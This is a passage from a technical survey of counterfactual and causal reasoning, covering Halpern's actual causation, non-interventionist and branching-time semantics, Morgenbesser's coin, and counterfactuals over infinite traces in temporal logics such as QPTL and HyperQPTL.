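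The definition also depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the dry forest, the lightning and the match are together a cause, but neither is a cause alone, like the two throws in the simple model. We can add a variable N, which is 1 if there is a match and no lightning, and say that the forest burns if there is lightning or N is 1. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But N is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. So the lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not even part of a cause.

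Halpern regards this as an advantage, because including N shows that we care whether the lightning started the fire. This argument is less convincing than the case of the rocks. BH represents a fact about the world, that Suzy's rock got there first, but N can have the same place in the equations even when neither the lightning nor the match came first. The definition therefore identifies causes only once we have a model that represents the right facts, and it gives no method for finding one.

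### Nearness between sets of rules

Halpern's definition uses interventions. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, aim to do without them. In their semantics, a possible world, which they call a state, has two parts:

- **A valuation** settles which basic sentences are true.
- **A causal base** is a set of rules, such as "if the player presses key 3, the character jumps". Every rule in the base must be true on the valuation.

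One state is at least as near to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and differs from the actual facts only where the other does too. A □→ C is true if C holds at all the nearest A-states. Lewis's "small miracle" is then defined precisely as a minimal change to the causal base that allows the antecedent to hold.

Many states are incomparable on this definition, so Lewis's comparability axiom fails. Simple counterfactuals can fail as well. Suppose nobody is pressing a key and the character is standing still. In some of the nearest states where the player presses key 3, the rule holds and the character jumps, while in others the rule is gone and the character stands still. The first kind keeps more rules and the second changes fewer facts, so neither is nearer.

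So it is true that the character might jump, but false that it would. To make the "would" claim true, Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues add to the antecedent that the rule stays in force. Fine's Nixon example raises the same problem. Lewis solved it by giving little or no weight to approximate resemblance after the button-press, but here every unchanged fact counts toward resemblance.

Incomparability is useful for defining causes, however. For the rocks, the rules are the equations above, plus two that make Suzy and Billy throw exactly when they decide to. Suppose that Suzy had not thrown, although both had decided to throw. The nearest states include these:

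- Only the rule connecting Suzy's throw to her decision is gone. Billy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters.
- That rule is gone, and so is the rule about when Billy's rock hits. His rock still doesn't hit, and the bottle survives.

If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might not have shattered, because the state where it survives breaks an extra rule but preserves the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Breaking the rule for a variable has the same effect as holding the variable at its actual value. If Billy had not thrown, only the rule connecting his throw to his decision would have to be broken. Nothing else would need to change, so the bottle would still have shattered.

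Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues generalise this in a theorem about models with yes-or-no variables and no feedback. They state that a combination of facts is an actual cause in Halpern's sense exactly when:

1. All the facts in the combination hold.
2. If all of them had been false and the outer facts had been the same, the effect might not have occurred.
3. For any smaller selection of the variables involved, whatever values they had, the effect would still have occurred if the outer facts had been the same.

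These conditions don't mention interventions or a set W. The word "might" covers the search for facts to hold fixed.

They also study how hard it is to check whether a given sentence is true at a given state. This would be easy with a complete list of states and their nearness, but the list can be exponentially long. They therefore supply only the state and a finite set of possible rules, and compute the rest as needed. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, as is testing a sentence for satisfiability when nesting is unlimited.

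To show that the checking problem is this hard, they use counterfactuals to imitate "for every truth value of p". If sentences p and q are both false and there are no rules, there are exactly two nearest states where "p or q" is true, one where only p is true and one where only q is. A counterfactual with this antecedent therefore checks both truth values of p. They also translate the checking problem into formulas with "for every" and "for some" over yes-or-no variables, which existing programs can test. They have not yet tried this.

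### Are interventions dispensable?

The theorem gives the right verdicts on Suzy and Billy, but it is false as stated, and the barometer is a counterexample. The example has three rules: the pressure is low exactly when there is a weather front, the barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low, and there is a storm exactly when the pressure is low. The front is an outer fact. In the actual situation there is a front, the pressure is low, the barometer reads low, and there is a storm.

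Suppose that the barometer had not read low, although the front was there. At least one rule must then be broken. If it is the barometer's rule, the pressure is still low and there is a storm. If it is the rule connecting the front to the pressure, the pressure and the barometer reading are normal and there is no storm. This second state changes more facts, but any state that keeps the rules for the barometer and the storm has to change all of those facts, so it is also among the nearest.

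If the barometer had not read low, there might therefore have been no storm. Condition 3 also holds, because without the barometer the only supposition left is that the front was there, as it actually was. The low reading thus counts as a cause of the storm, and by the same reasoning Suzy's hitting the bottle counts as a cause of her throwing the rock. On Halpern's definition the low reading is not a cause, because setting the barometer to another value has no effect on the pressure or the storm.

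The mistake is in the proof that every nearest state matches the result of some intervention. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues argue that a mismatch would require a loop of causes, but it can also arise when a state breaks a rule further upstream. The connection does hold in one direction, because whenever the effect disappears after an intervention that holds some variables at their actual values, it also disappears in one of the nearest states. But some nearest states do not result from any such intervention.

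We can block the counterexample by adding to the antecedent that the rule for the pressure stays in force, as with the key and the jump, but then we must specify which rules may break. An intervention settles this because it replaces only the equations for the variables we set. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues have shown that comparing rules and facts can imitate interventions in some cases, but not that we can do without the information that interventions use.

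### A definition for any theory of counterfactuals

Halpern and Pass separate the definition of causation from the theory of counterfactuals. Their definition applies to any framework in which we can evaluate counterfactuals, including Lewis's and Stalnaker's. We first choose a set of allowed background conditions. Then A is an actual cause of B if:

1. A and B are both true.
2. There is a true allowed condition D such that if A had been false and D true, B would have been false.
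3. No strictly weaker allowed statement that follows from A could replace A in condition 2.

For Suzy's throw, D is "Billy's rock does not hit the bottle". If she had not thrown and his rock had not hit, the bottle would not have shattered. The definition doesn't mention interventions, and A and B can be more complicated than settings of variables, such as claims about what someone believes.

The result now depends on the ranking of worlds. Suppose the nearest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where neither of them throws. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy had not thrown, so his throw counts as a cause. To prevent this backtracking, we can require every allowed condition to include the actual outer facts, or use a ranking that keeps those facts fixed unless the antecedent changes them. Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with Halpern's if the ranking is of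 this kind and also matches the equations of a recursive model, given a suitable choice of background conditions. So a definition of causation doesn't need interventions if the ranking already reflects what depends on what, but Lewis could not assume that it does.

The choice of background conditions also affects what counts as a cause. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he can defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On Halpern's definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have prevented it by entering the right code. On Halpern and Pass's definition, if the allowed conditions only state the values of variables, the answer depends on what Bob would have done if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, he would presumably have entered a wrong one, so on this definition his running away was not a cause.

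To agree with Halpern's definition, we also have to allow conditions like "Bob runs away or enters the right code". This condition is true because Bob runs away, and if he had not run away but the condition had still been true, he would have entered the right code. Halpern and Pass think the verdict without such conditions is more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but that Halpern's verdict may be better for a one-digit code, which Bob could easily have guessed.

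Allowing every condition with "or" would make the definition trivial, because any truth would then meet condition 2 for the shattering. For example, "Paris is in France or the bottle is intact" is true. If Paris had not been in France and this condition had still been true, the bottle would have been intact, so Paris's being in France would meet condition 2. Halpern and Pass are exploring whether to allow only a few alternatives, or only normal ones.

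## How do counterfactuals work when the future branches?

A causal model can leave out time because its equations specify only what depends on what. But what is possible often changes with time. At noon, you can still bet on a coin toss that takes place at 12:05. Once the coin has landed, you can no longer bet, though you could have. Branching time represents this with a tree, which suggests a simple account of nearness in which a possible course of events is nearer to the actual one the later it branches off from it.

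### Moments and histories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* describes histories as complete possible developments of a system and moments as their smallest slices in time. Two histories can coincide for a while and then divide. A branching-time structure is a set of moments ordered by "earlier than", where if two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of them is earlier than the other. Each moment therefore has a single past but possibly many futures. A history is a set of moments in a single line, to which no other moment can be added without breaking the line.

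Suppose that at noon you decide whether to bet on heads, and at 12:05 someone tosses a fair coin. Nothing determines in advance how it will land. Four histories pass through the moment at noon.

| History | Moment at 12:01 | Moment at 12:05 | Do you win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (actual) | a: you have declined | a1: heads | no |
| h2 | a: you have declined | a2: tails | no |
| h3 | b: you have bet on heads | b1: heads | yes |
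| h4 | b: you have bet on heads | b2: tails | no |

Sentences about the future are true or false at a moment *on a history*. "The coin will land heads" is true at moment a on history h1, because heads comes up later on h1, but false at a on h2. A sentence is settled at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. At a, it is settled that you did not bet, but not how the coin will land. At a1, both are settled.

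These definitions don't require histories to literally share moments. In *Conditionals in selection semantics*, Cariani (2019) uses whole worlds that are duplicates of each other up to a certain time, an approach he regards as neutral on whether histories share moments.

### The latest branch is nearest

Thomason and Gupta (1980) combined trees of this kind with Stalnaker's selection functions in *A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time*. Their central principle is that similarity in the past takes priority over similarity in the future when we compare histories.

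Evaluating counterfactuals requires more of the tree than evaluating tenses does. "Will" and "was" shift us to other moments on the same history, and "settled" shifts us to other histories through the same moment. But no history through a1 contains a bet, so to evaluate "if you had bet" at a1, we have to look at b1 and b2, which occur at the same time on other branches.

Wawer and Wroński, in *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals*, give a simpler theory than Thomason and Gupta's. Their selection function s takes an antecedent A and a moment m on a history h, and returns a moment m′ on a history h′ that meets three conditions:

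1. A is true at m′ on h′.
2. m′ occurs at the same time as m.
3. No history that shares more with h makes A true at that time. In symbols, if h ∩ h′ ⊂ h ∩ h″, then A is false on h″ at the moment that occurs at the same time as m.

A □→ C is true at m on h, relative to s, if C is true at the moment and history that s returns.

Much of Lewis's theory follows from the shape of the tree. The part of h that another history shares is always an initial stretch of h, and of any two initial stretches, one contains the other. So any two histories can be compared in nearness to h, and the histories that share at least a given stretch of h form something like one of Lewis's spheres. Centering also follows, because no history shares more with h than h itself does. So if A is true at m on h, the function must return m and h.

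The tree has a direction of time built in, whereas Lewis tried to explain why the past does not depend on the future. But this built-in direction avoids the problem of Elga's egg. Each moment has only one past, so two histories that have divided never share a moment again, however alike they become. A history in which Gretta never cracked the egg is therefore no closer to ours for matching it after 8:05.

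Miracles are also unnecessary if the laws left open whether you would bet. But if the laws are deterministic, a tree of lawful histories has no branches. In *Temporal and Circumstantial Dependence in Counterfactual Modals*, Abusch interprets "might have" by reference to circumstances, so her analysis also works in deterministic models, which gives it an advantage over branching-time accounts of the phrase.

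The rule can also place the branch too late. Suppose you left your bicycle unlocked from nine to five and nobody took it, though a thief could have done so at any time. Among the histories with a theft, the thief comes just before five in the one that shares most with ours. The rule therefore implies that if someone had stolen the bicycle, they would have done so at the last minute, which we have no reason to believe. Wawer and Wroński set aside this "late departure" problem, along with the possibility that histories branch off later and later with no latest one.

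### "Would" and "would necessarily"

Suppose a fair coin stayed in your pocket. The histories where you toss it and it lands heads branch off at the same moment as those where it lands tails, so the three conditions allow either to be selected. Like Stalnaker, Wawer and Wroński handle the tie with supervaluations, but they consider every history through the moment as well as every selection function that meets the conditions. "If you had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is then neither true nor false.

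They use this to argue that "would" does not mean "would necessarily", although Lewis and Pollock both thought that counterfactuals express a kind of necessity. Compare:

- If you had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads.
- If you had tossed the coin, it would necessarily have landed heads.

Our degree of belief in "if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads" is about 0.5, whereas our degree of belief in "if the coin had been tossed, it would necessarily have landed heads" is about 0. Wawer and Wroński's semantics distinguishes the two sentences by making only the "necessarily" sentence false, but they are true at exactly the same moments. If we should assert only what is true, we may therefore assert one exactly when we may assert the other, which would explain why they are easy to confuse. It would also explain why "it might have landed tails" is a good objection to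 someone who says that the coin would have landed heads, even though it does not contradict them.

Bas van Fraassen's *A Temporal Framework for Conditionals and Chance*, published in the same 1980 volume as Thomason and Gupta's paper, brings in chance. A tree shows which futures are open at a moment but not how likely they are. We can add this by assigning, at each moment, a probability to every set of histories through it, with whatever is settled getting probability 1. A counterfactual can then have a probability between 0 and 1 even when no fact settles it. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, discusses evaluating counterfactuals by going back to a time when the antecedent still had a reasonable chance, then taking the probability of the consequent. That may help with the bicycle, since the time we go back to need not be the last possible one.

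### Conditionals about what is settled

Thomason and Gupta credit Walter Edelberg with first seeing the importance of an inference that connects conditionals with what is settled. Its apparent validity led them to a much more complicated theory than the rule about shared pasts. Wawer and Wroński's theory validates one such connection:

- If A had been so, C would have been so.
- If A had been so, it would have been settled that A was so.
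- Therefore, if A had been so, it would have been settled that C was so.

Suppose both premises are true at a moment m, and A is false there. Let m′ be the moment the selection function returns for A.

1. By the premise about settledness, A is true at m′ on every history through m′.
2. All these histories run together up to m′, and they left the actual history before m′. So they share equally much with it, and the function could have returned any of them.
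3. The premise that C would have been so is true whichever history the function returns. So C is true at m′ on all of them, which means that C is settled there.

The inference fails without the premise about settledness. "If the coin had been going to land heads, it would have been going to land heads" is trivially true, but it does not imply that the result would have been settled before the toss.

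Selections made at different times must also be consistent with each other, and Wawer and Wroński's three conditions do not ensure this. With the untossed coin, the same selection function can return a heads-history for "you tossed the coin" at one o'clock and a tails-history for the same antecedent at two. It would then be true at one and false at two that the coin would have landed heads, although nothing relevant happened in between. Supervaluations don't solve this problem, because "if it is now true that the coin would have landed heads, it will still be true in an hour" should be true on every selection, and it is false on this one. One remedy is to choose a single future for each moment off the actual history and keep that choice fixed as time passes.

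### Morgenbesser's coin

Return to the bet. You declined, and the coin landed heads. At 12:05 your friend says:

- If you had bet on heads, you would have won.

In *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, Phillips (2007) explains that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser drew attention to cases in which a bet has no causal influence on how a coin falls.

But sharing the past does not make the sentence true. At a1 on h1, the nearest history with a bet could be h3, where you win, or h4, where you lose. They tie because both left h1 at noon, so the sentence is false on Lewis's clause and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. The only thing that favours h3 is that the coin lands heads there, as it actually did, and this happens after the branch.

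We can't let every later resemblance break ties, because then Tichý's Jones would still have worn his hat on a dry day. The rule should keep the coin's result, which had nothing to do with your refusal to bet, but not Jones's wearing his hat, which he did because of the rain.

Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence*, therefore holds fixed the facts that are causally independent of the antecedent, which makes h3 nearer than h4 and the sentence true. Causal models give the same result with no extra rule. Let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* uses the equation W = B × H, with the actual values B = 0 and H = 1. Setting B to 1 leaves H at 1, so W = 1.

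Paul Noordhof prefers probabilistic independence, on which we keep a later fact if the antecedent makes no difference to its probability. The coin passes this test, because the chance of heads is 1/2 with or without your bet. In *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, he argues that Schaffer's causal test keeps too many facts. Fred takes his hat on a rainy day without noticing the rain. If it had been dry, he might have noticed that and left his hat at home, or he might not have. The rain did not cause him to take the hat, and dry weather would not definitely have caused him to leave it. Schaffer's test therefore counts the hat as independent of the rain, so Fred would still have taken it if it had been dry. That seems wrong, since he might not have.

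Comparing chances can also hold fixed facts that it shouldn't. Suppose that, if you had bet, the croupier would have put the coin aside and tossed another fair one. The chance of heads is 1/2 either way, so the test holds heads fixed, but we have no reason to think that the other coin would have landed heads. A defender of the probabilistic test could ask instead about the chance that the original coin lands heads at 12:05, which would have been 0. The test then depends on describing the later fact specifically enough.

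### Does causation come first?

Schaffer's rule uses causation to decide which history is nearest, so Lewis could not adopt it without making his definition of causation circular. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, describes this as a widely accepted threat to Lewis's project, and replies that the sentence about the bet may not be true. Michael Slote, who reported Morgenbesser's observation in 1978, had already considered the reply that, since the coin was random, it might have come up differently if you had bet. Goodsell (2022), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, also argues, using a closely related thought experiment, that we are wrong to infer counterfactual independence from causal independence.

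Phillips's other example makes this answer harder to accept. Champ just misses a plane, which then crashes because of unexpected, undetermined events. He says with relief, "If I had caught that plane, I would probably be dead." If the crash doesn't carry over to the histories where he catches the plane, he should say that he would almost certainly have been fine, because the chance of a crash was tiny when he missed the plane. Correcting a remark about a bet is easier to accept than correcting Champ, whose relief seems perfectly reasonable.

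Lewis's project could survive if a suitable form of independence can be defined without presupposing causation. One candidate uses Noordhof's probabilities, and another uses relativity's limits on what can influence what. *Branching Space-Time* (Belnap 1992) combines branching time with relativistic space-time, replacing the tree's moments, which each cover the whole world, with possible events at single points. *Counterfactuals and historical possibility* (Placek and Müller 2005) uses this framework to define a partial ordering of "comparative closeness" for counterfactuals, including those about lost bets, without relying on a vague notion of similarity.

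To see how space can help, suppose that you decline the bet on Earth while someone tosses the coin on Mars, too soon afterwards for light to travel between the two events. If we compare histories by the events they share, the result on Mars now counts:

- h1 and h3 share the toss and its result, and differ only in what your decision can affect.
- h1 and h4 differ in all of that and in the result too, so h3 is nearer than h4.

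So you would have won. The ordering is only partial. Histories h2 (no bet, tails) and h3 each share something with h1 that the other lacks, so neither is nearer to h1.

This approach needs no list of causes, though it takes as basic an ordering of events that Belnap calls causal. It does not help in the ordinary case where you stand next to the person tossing the coin. Light has time to travel from you to the coin, so the ordering alone leaves open whether your bet affects it. We still seem to need causal or probabilistic information that the tree does not contain.

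### When the future depends on people's choices

Sometimes the later event does depend on the antecedent, and we rely on knowing how someone would have reacted. In *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals*, Canavotto and Pacuit (2022) study such cases in stit ("sees to it that") logic, a logic of agency in branching time.

In their example, David chooses whether Max or Maxine will toss a coin, then bets on heads or tails. Max and Maxine each have a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Max can see which is which and always tosses the one that makes David lose. Maxine can't see hers, so she picks one at random. David chooses Max and bets heads, Max tosses the two-tailed coin, and David loses. It seems true that if David had bet tails, he would still have lost.

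Two histories in which David bets tails branch off at the moment of his bet. Max tosses the two-headed coin in one and the two-tailed coin in the other. Both share the same past with the actual history, so shared past can't tell us which is closer. Keeping Max's actual coin, the two-tailed one, would wrongly favor the history where David wins. Canavotto and Pacuit instead mark actions as deviant when they don't fit how the agent normally chooses. Tossing the two-tailed coin after a bet on tails is deviant for Max, so we prefer the history where he tosses the two-headed one. Deviant actions are still possible, as when someone who normally cheats at cards plays fairly. By contrast, someone hit in the legs by a heavy rolling ball can't help falling.

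Suppose David had chosen Maxine and bet heads, and she had happened to toss the two-tailed coin. Would he have won if he had bet tails? Canavotto and Pacuit compare two kinds of model. In rewind models, which follow Lewis, we return to David's bet and let things run forward again. Neither of Maxine's choices is deviant, so he might have either won or lost. Independence models are a response to counterexamples like Morgenbesser's. If we hold Maxine's choice fixed because she could not see the bet, David would have won.

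Canavotto and Pacuit also consider counterfactuals at moments reached by a deviant action. If Max has just broken his usual policy by letting David win, we have to decide whether he would have followed the policy had David bet the other way, or whether his lapse is evidence that he had given it up.

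## How can a counterfactual be checked over an endless sequence of states?

A branching tree shows every course that events could take, but engineers who test a machine often have only one, such as a log of how an elevator moved, and want to know what would have happened if it had moved differently. Many machines run indefinitely, so computer scientists model a run as a trace, an infinite sequence of states. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, treat traces as possible worlds and combine Lewis's semantics with a logic of time. With this approach, there may be no nearest trace, and Lewis's clause for "would" gives wrong answers.

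### An elevator with three floors

Their example is an elevator that serves a bottom, a middle and a top floor. At each moment it goes either up or down. Going up from the top leaves it at the top, and going down from the bottom leaves it at the bottom. It starts at the bottom, and on the actual trace t it goes back and forth between the bottom and the middle forever:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... |
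|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | bottom | middle | bottom | middle | bottom | ... |
| Move | up | down | up | down | up | ... |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces with four operators:

| Operator | True at time n if |
|---|---|
| next A | A is true at time n + 1. |
| A until B | B is true at n or some later time, and A is true at every time from n until then. |
| eventually A | A is true at n or some later time. |
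| always A | A is true at n and every later time. |

A sentence is true of a trace if it is true at time 0. We can combine the operators. "Always eventually at the bottom" means the elevator is at the bottom infinitely often, which is true of t. "Eventually always down" means from some time on it only goes down, which is false of t.

LTL cannot express that the elevator is at the bottom at some odd-numbered time. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore use a stronger logic, QPTL, which adds the quantifier "there is a proposition q such that". If q is false at time 0 and switches value at every step, it is true at exactly the odd times. QPTL can express every ω-regular property, meaning every property of infinite sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise.

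### Comparing traces by their changes

Finkbeiner and Siber treat trace u as at least as near to t as trace v if u's moves differ from t's only at times when v's do too. A trace that goes down at time 0 and then makes the same moves as t differs only at time 0. A trace that always goes down differs at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, so it is further away. We can ignore the floors because the moves determine them.

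This ordering is reflexive and transitive, and t is nearer to itself than any other trace is. But the ordering is not total, because if u differs from t only at time 0 and v differs from t only at time 2, neither set of changes includes the other, so neither trace is at least as near as the other. We could make the ordering total by counting changes, but then all traces with infinitely many changes would be equally near to t.

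### A supposition with no nearest trace

Consider this sentence about t:

- If the elevator had eventually only moved down, it would eventually have stayed at the bottom.

It seems true, because two moves down are always enough to reach the bottom. But there is no nearest trace where the antecedent holds:

- Always going down changes the moves at times 0, 2, 4, 6, ...
- Going up once, and then always down, changes the moves at times 2, 4, 6, ...
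- Going up, down, up, and then always down, changes the moves at times 4, 6, ...

No trace on which the elevator eventually only goes down is nearest to the actual one. Any such trace replaces infinitely many of the actual moves up, and restoring one of them gives a nearer trace on which the elevator still eventually only goes down. The limit assumption therefore fails for this ordering.

As with Lewis's line, there are no nearest traces, so checking only those would make the counterfactual true whatever its consequent. We therefore need Lewis's clause. We can use the trace that always goes down as the cut-off, since the elevator eventually stays at the bottom on every trace that satisfies the antecedent and is at least as near as that one.

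Stalnaker's reply, that we may ignore tiny differences, is harder to use here, because each difference is a whole ride in the elevator. But the ordering has an odd consequence of its own. For every even time n, this is true:

- If the elevator had eventually only moved down, it would still have gone up at time n.

We can always restore the ride at time n, and every trace nearer than the resulting trace keeps that ride too. It follows that the elevator would still have made its millionth ride up, which we have no reason to believe. The stolen bicycle example raised the same problem. As in the line example, the consequents cannot all be true together with the antecedent.

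We can restore the limit assumption by choosing a different ordering. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) discusses one that adds a condition: if u differs from t infinitely often in some respect, u counts as nearer than v only if u and v agree completely in that respect. No two traces on which the elevator eventually only goes down are then comparable, so all of them are nearest. The claim that the elevator would still have made its millionth ride is no longer true, which seems right. But the always-down trace now counts as nearest even though it drops rides that the antecedent allows it to keep. Computing with this ordering also takes much more computation.

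### Two cut-offs that disagree

The second problem concerns this sentence:

- If the elevator had at some time gone up twice in a row, it would have been at the top at time 2.

The nearest traces where the antecedent holds are those that change a single "down" to "up" at an odd time. They are incomparable, because each makes a different change. If the change is at time 1, the elevator is at the top at time 2. If it is at time 3, the elevator is at the bottom at time 2 and reaches the top only at time 4. So the counterfactual should be false.

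The counterfactual is true under Lewis's clause, which requires only one cut-off that works. Let u be the trace with the change at time 1. The only antecedent-trace at least as near as u is u itself, and in u the elevator is at the top at time 2.

But if we use the trace with the change at time 3 as the cut-off, it is also true that the elevator would *not* have been at the top at time 2. Two cut-offs never conflict like this in a total ordering. Here A □→ C and A □→ not-C are both true, but A □→ (C and not-C) is false because A is possible. Lewis's clause therefore violates the conjunction axiom when the ordering is partial. His "might" also gives the wrong result. Since the elevator would not have been at the top at time 2, it is false that it might have been, even though it is also true that it would have been.

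Finkbeiner and Siber propose a stronger operator, which they call "Universal Would". With this operator, A □→ C is true if, for every A-trace v, there is an A-trace u that meets two conditions:

1. u is at least as near as v.
2. C holds on every A-trace at least as near as u.

So for the sentence to be true, we must be able to reach a cut-off from any A-trace by moving nearer. Suppose v is the trace with the change at time 3. No other A-trace is at least as near, so u has to be v, and in v the elevator is not at the top at time 2. The sentence is therefore false, but "It would eventually have stayed at the bottom" is still true.

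When there are finitely many worlds, the stronger operator requires C to hold at every nearest A-world, which is the condition that Burgess's axioms describe. Finkbeiner and Siber also prove that it agrees with Lewis's operator on total orderings. If no trace makes A true, both operators make the counterfactual true. Otherwise:

- **From "Universal Would" to Lewis:** take any A-trace v. The trace u that we find for it is the cut-off Lewis needs.
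- **From Lewis to "Universal Would":** let u be Lewis's cut-off and v any A-trace. Because the ordering is total, either u is at least as near as v or v is at least as near as u. If u is, it also works for v. If v is, then v is its own cut-off, because every A-trace at least as near as v is also at least as near as u.

The matching "might" counterfactual, "if A, C might hold", is the negation of the stronger "if A, C would not hold". It is true if there is an A-trace v such that, for every A-trace at least as near as v, some trace at least as near as that one satisfies both A and C. On this definition, the elevator might have been at the top at time 2, which is the correct result.

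### Letting a computer decide

Finkbeiner and Siber add both pairs of operators to QPTL. In the resulting logic, we can join counterfactuals with "and" and "not", but we can't put one inside another. They prove that a computer can answer two questions:

- **Satisfiability:** is the sentence true of at least one trace?
- **Trace checking:** is the sentence true of a given trace?

This method works only if QPTL formulas can define both the ordering and the set of possible traces, as they can for the elevator. For trace checking, the trace must also be a lasso, meaning a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. The elevator's trace t is a lasso with the loop "up, down". The restriction to lassos matters little in practice. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* that any system that violates an LTL property does so on some lasso.

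The proof turns a counterfactual into a claim about several traces:

1. Write out the definition of the counterfactual. For "Universal Would", this has the form "for every trace v there is a trace u such that, for every trace x, ...".
2. Express this in HyperQPTL, a logic whose sentences can compare traces with each other. "u is at least as near as v" becomes "always, if u's move differs from t's, so does v's".
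3. Use a known method for deciding whether a HyperQPTL sentence is true of all the traces that a given finite machine can produce. For satisfiability, use a machine that can produce every trace, and ask whether the counterfactual is true of one of them. For trace checking, add a formula that only the given lasso satisfies.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a HyperQPTL sentence is satisfiable, because its models are sets of traces. A counterfactual is true or false of a single trace, so the proof avoids this problem and needs only the method in step 3. It also helps that the systems here have finitely many states, unlike Ibeling and Icard's programs.

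These methods can still be impractically slow. QPTL's complexity is non-elementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed, and each counterfactual adds to the work. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest using LTL instead in practice, because efficient tools exist for the version of LTL that compares traces.

### Halpern's causes as a counterfactual

The same logic can express Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change the cause. Finkbeiner and Siber do this for yes-or-no variables by giving each variable two extra propositions:

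- **An intervention switch** changes the variable from its actual value.
- **A reset switch** returns the variable to its actual value, whatever its equation says.

Everything happens at time 0 because Halpern's definition does not involve time. Nearness depends only on the intervention switches, so traces that differ only in their reset switches are equally near.

In the Suzy and Billy example, if we turn on the intervention switch for Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters. But a tied trace also has the reset switch on for "Billy's rock hits", so his rock misses, as it actually did, and the bottle survives. Therefore, if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived. If we instead turn on the intervention switch for Billy's throw, the bottle shatters whichever reset switches we use.

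Lewis's original "might" is the right operator here. In a partial ordering, it requires every minimal intervention to have some combination of resets that prevents the effect. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a list of candidates gives exactly the actual causes when three things are true:

1. All the candidates and the effect are true.
2. If at least one candidate had been false, the effect might not have occurred.
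3. We can't widen the antecedent "at least one candidate is false" without making the might-counterfactual false.

In the example of a dry forest with a match but no lightning, the causes of the fire are the match and the fire itself, because Halpern's definition counts any event as a cause of itself.

This encoding builds interventions into the worlds, whereas Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues try to do without them. The encoding therefore shows that Halpern's definition can be expressed in a logic of counterfactuals, but not that interventions are unnecessary.

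### Causes that unfold over time

Halpern's causes are settings of particular variables. On an endless run, we would need separate variables for each moment, and the cause could be an infinite list of events. Such a list would not tell us whether one of the events would have been enough. Coenen and colleagues therefore let a cause be a temporal property, such as "the user eventually makes a request". They consider systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, and look for a property of the inputs that causes a property of the outputs. On a given run, C is the cause of E if:

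1. C and E both hold on the run.
2. On the nearest runs where C fails, E fails too.
3. No stricter property meets conditions 1 and 2.

Their example is an arbiter, a device that shares a resource between two users by granting them access one at a time. A badly designed arbiter grants access to each user in turn, whether or not they have asked. Suppose user 1 keeps making requests and getting access. To test whether "user 1 eventually makes a request" is the cause of "user 1 eventually gets access", we remove all of user 1's requests and leave user 2's as they are. The bad arbiter still gives user 1 access, so the request is not the cause. A good arbiter never gives user 1 access in this case, so condition 2 holds.

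Coenen and colleagues also allow resets like Halpern's. Suppose user 1 requests access at times 0 and 1 and gets it once, because of the first request. Without the first request, the second would take effect. But we may reset the arbiter to the state it was actually in after the second request, when it did not grant access again. User 1 then never gets access, so the first request counts as a cause.

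No property of single traces can tell us whether C is a cause of E. Let system 2 produce all the runs that system 1 can produce and some others. Suppose that a different input would have prevented E in system 2, but nothing could have prevented it in system 1. Then C can be a cause of E on a run in system 2 but not on the same run in system 1. Any property that all of system 2's runs have, all of system 1's runs have too, so a test based on such a property would wrongly count C as a cause in system 1. A test for causes therefore has to compare runs with each other. Coenen and colleagues do this with the logic HyperQPTL, and show that a computer can check whether a given ω-regular property is the cause of an ω-regular effect on a lasso.

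### The cause as a region around the actual run

Condition 2 mentions the nearest runs where C fails, so it is met trivially when there are none. Coenen and colleagues prevented this by comparing only runs that violate C in the same way at the same times. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead follow Lewis and change the condition:

- For every run where C fails, there is a run at least as near where C and E both fail.

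This provably gives the same causes as the original whenever the limit assumption holds and the actual inputs allow only one run. It also makes it possible to use the simple ordering by inclusion, and computing causes is then much faster in experiments.

The new condition leads to a simple description of causes. Call a run protected if E holds on every run at least as near to the actual one. Nearness here depends only on inputs, so runs with the same inputs tie. The cause of E, if there is one, is the property of being protected:

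1. This property meets the new condition. If a run is not protected, some run at least as near lacks E. That run is not protected either, because it is at least as near as itself.
2. Any property C that meets the condition holds on every protected run. If C failed on a protected run, there would be a run at least as near that lacks E, but a protected run has none.
3. So being protected is the strictest property that meets the condition, and no effect has two different causes.

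E has no cause only if the same inputs could have led to a run without E. In that case, the actual run itself is not protected.

Suppose that an alarm sounds whenever someone presses a red button, and also if someone presses a green button at the start. In fact, someone presses the red button at every moment and nobody presses the green one. What causes the alarm to sound at least once?

| Candidate | Verdict |
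|---|---|
| Someone always presses the red button. | Too strict. If they had skipped one press, the alarm would still have sounded. |
| Someone eventually presses the red button. | This is the cause. |
| Someone eventually presses the red button, or presses the green one at the start. | Not strict enough, because "someone eventually presses the red button" also meets the condition. |

A run on which someone presses only the green button has the effect, but it is not protected, because the run on which nobody presses anything is nearer to the actual one and the alarm is silent there.

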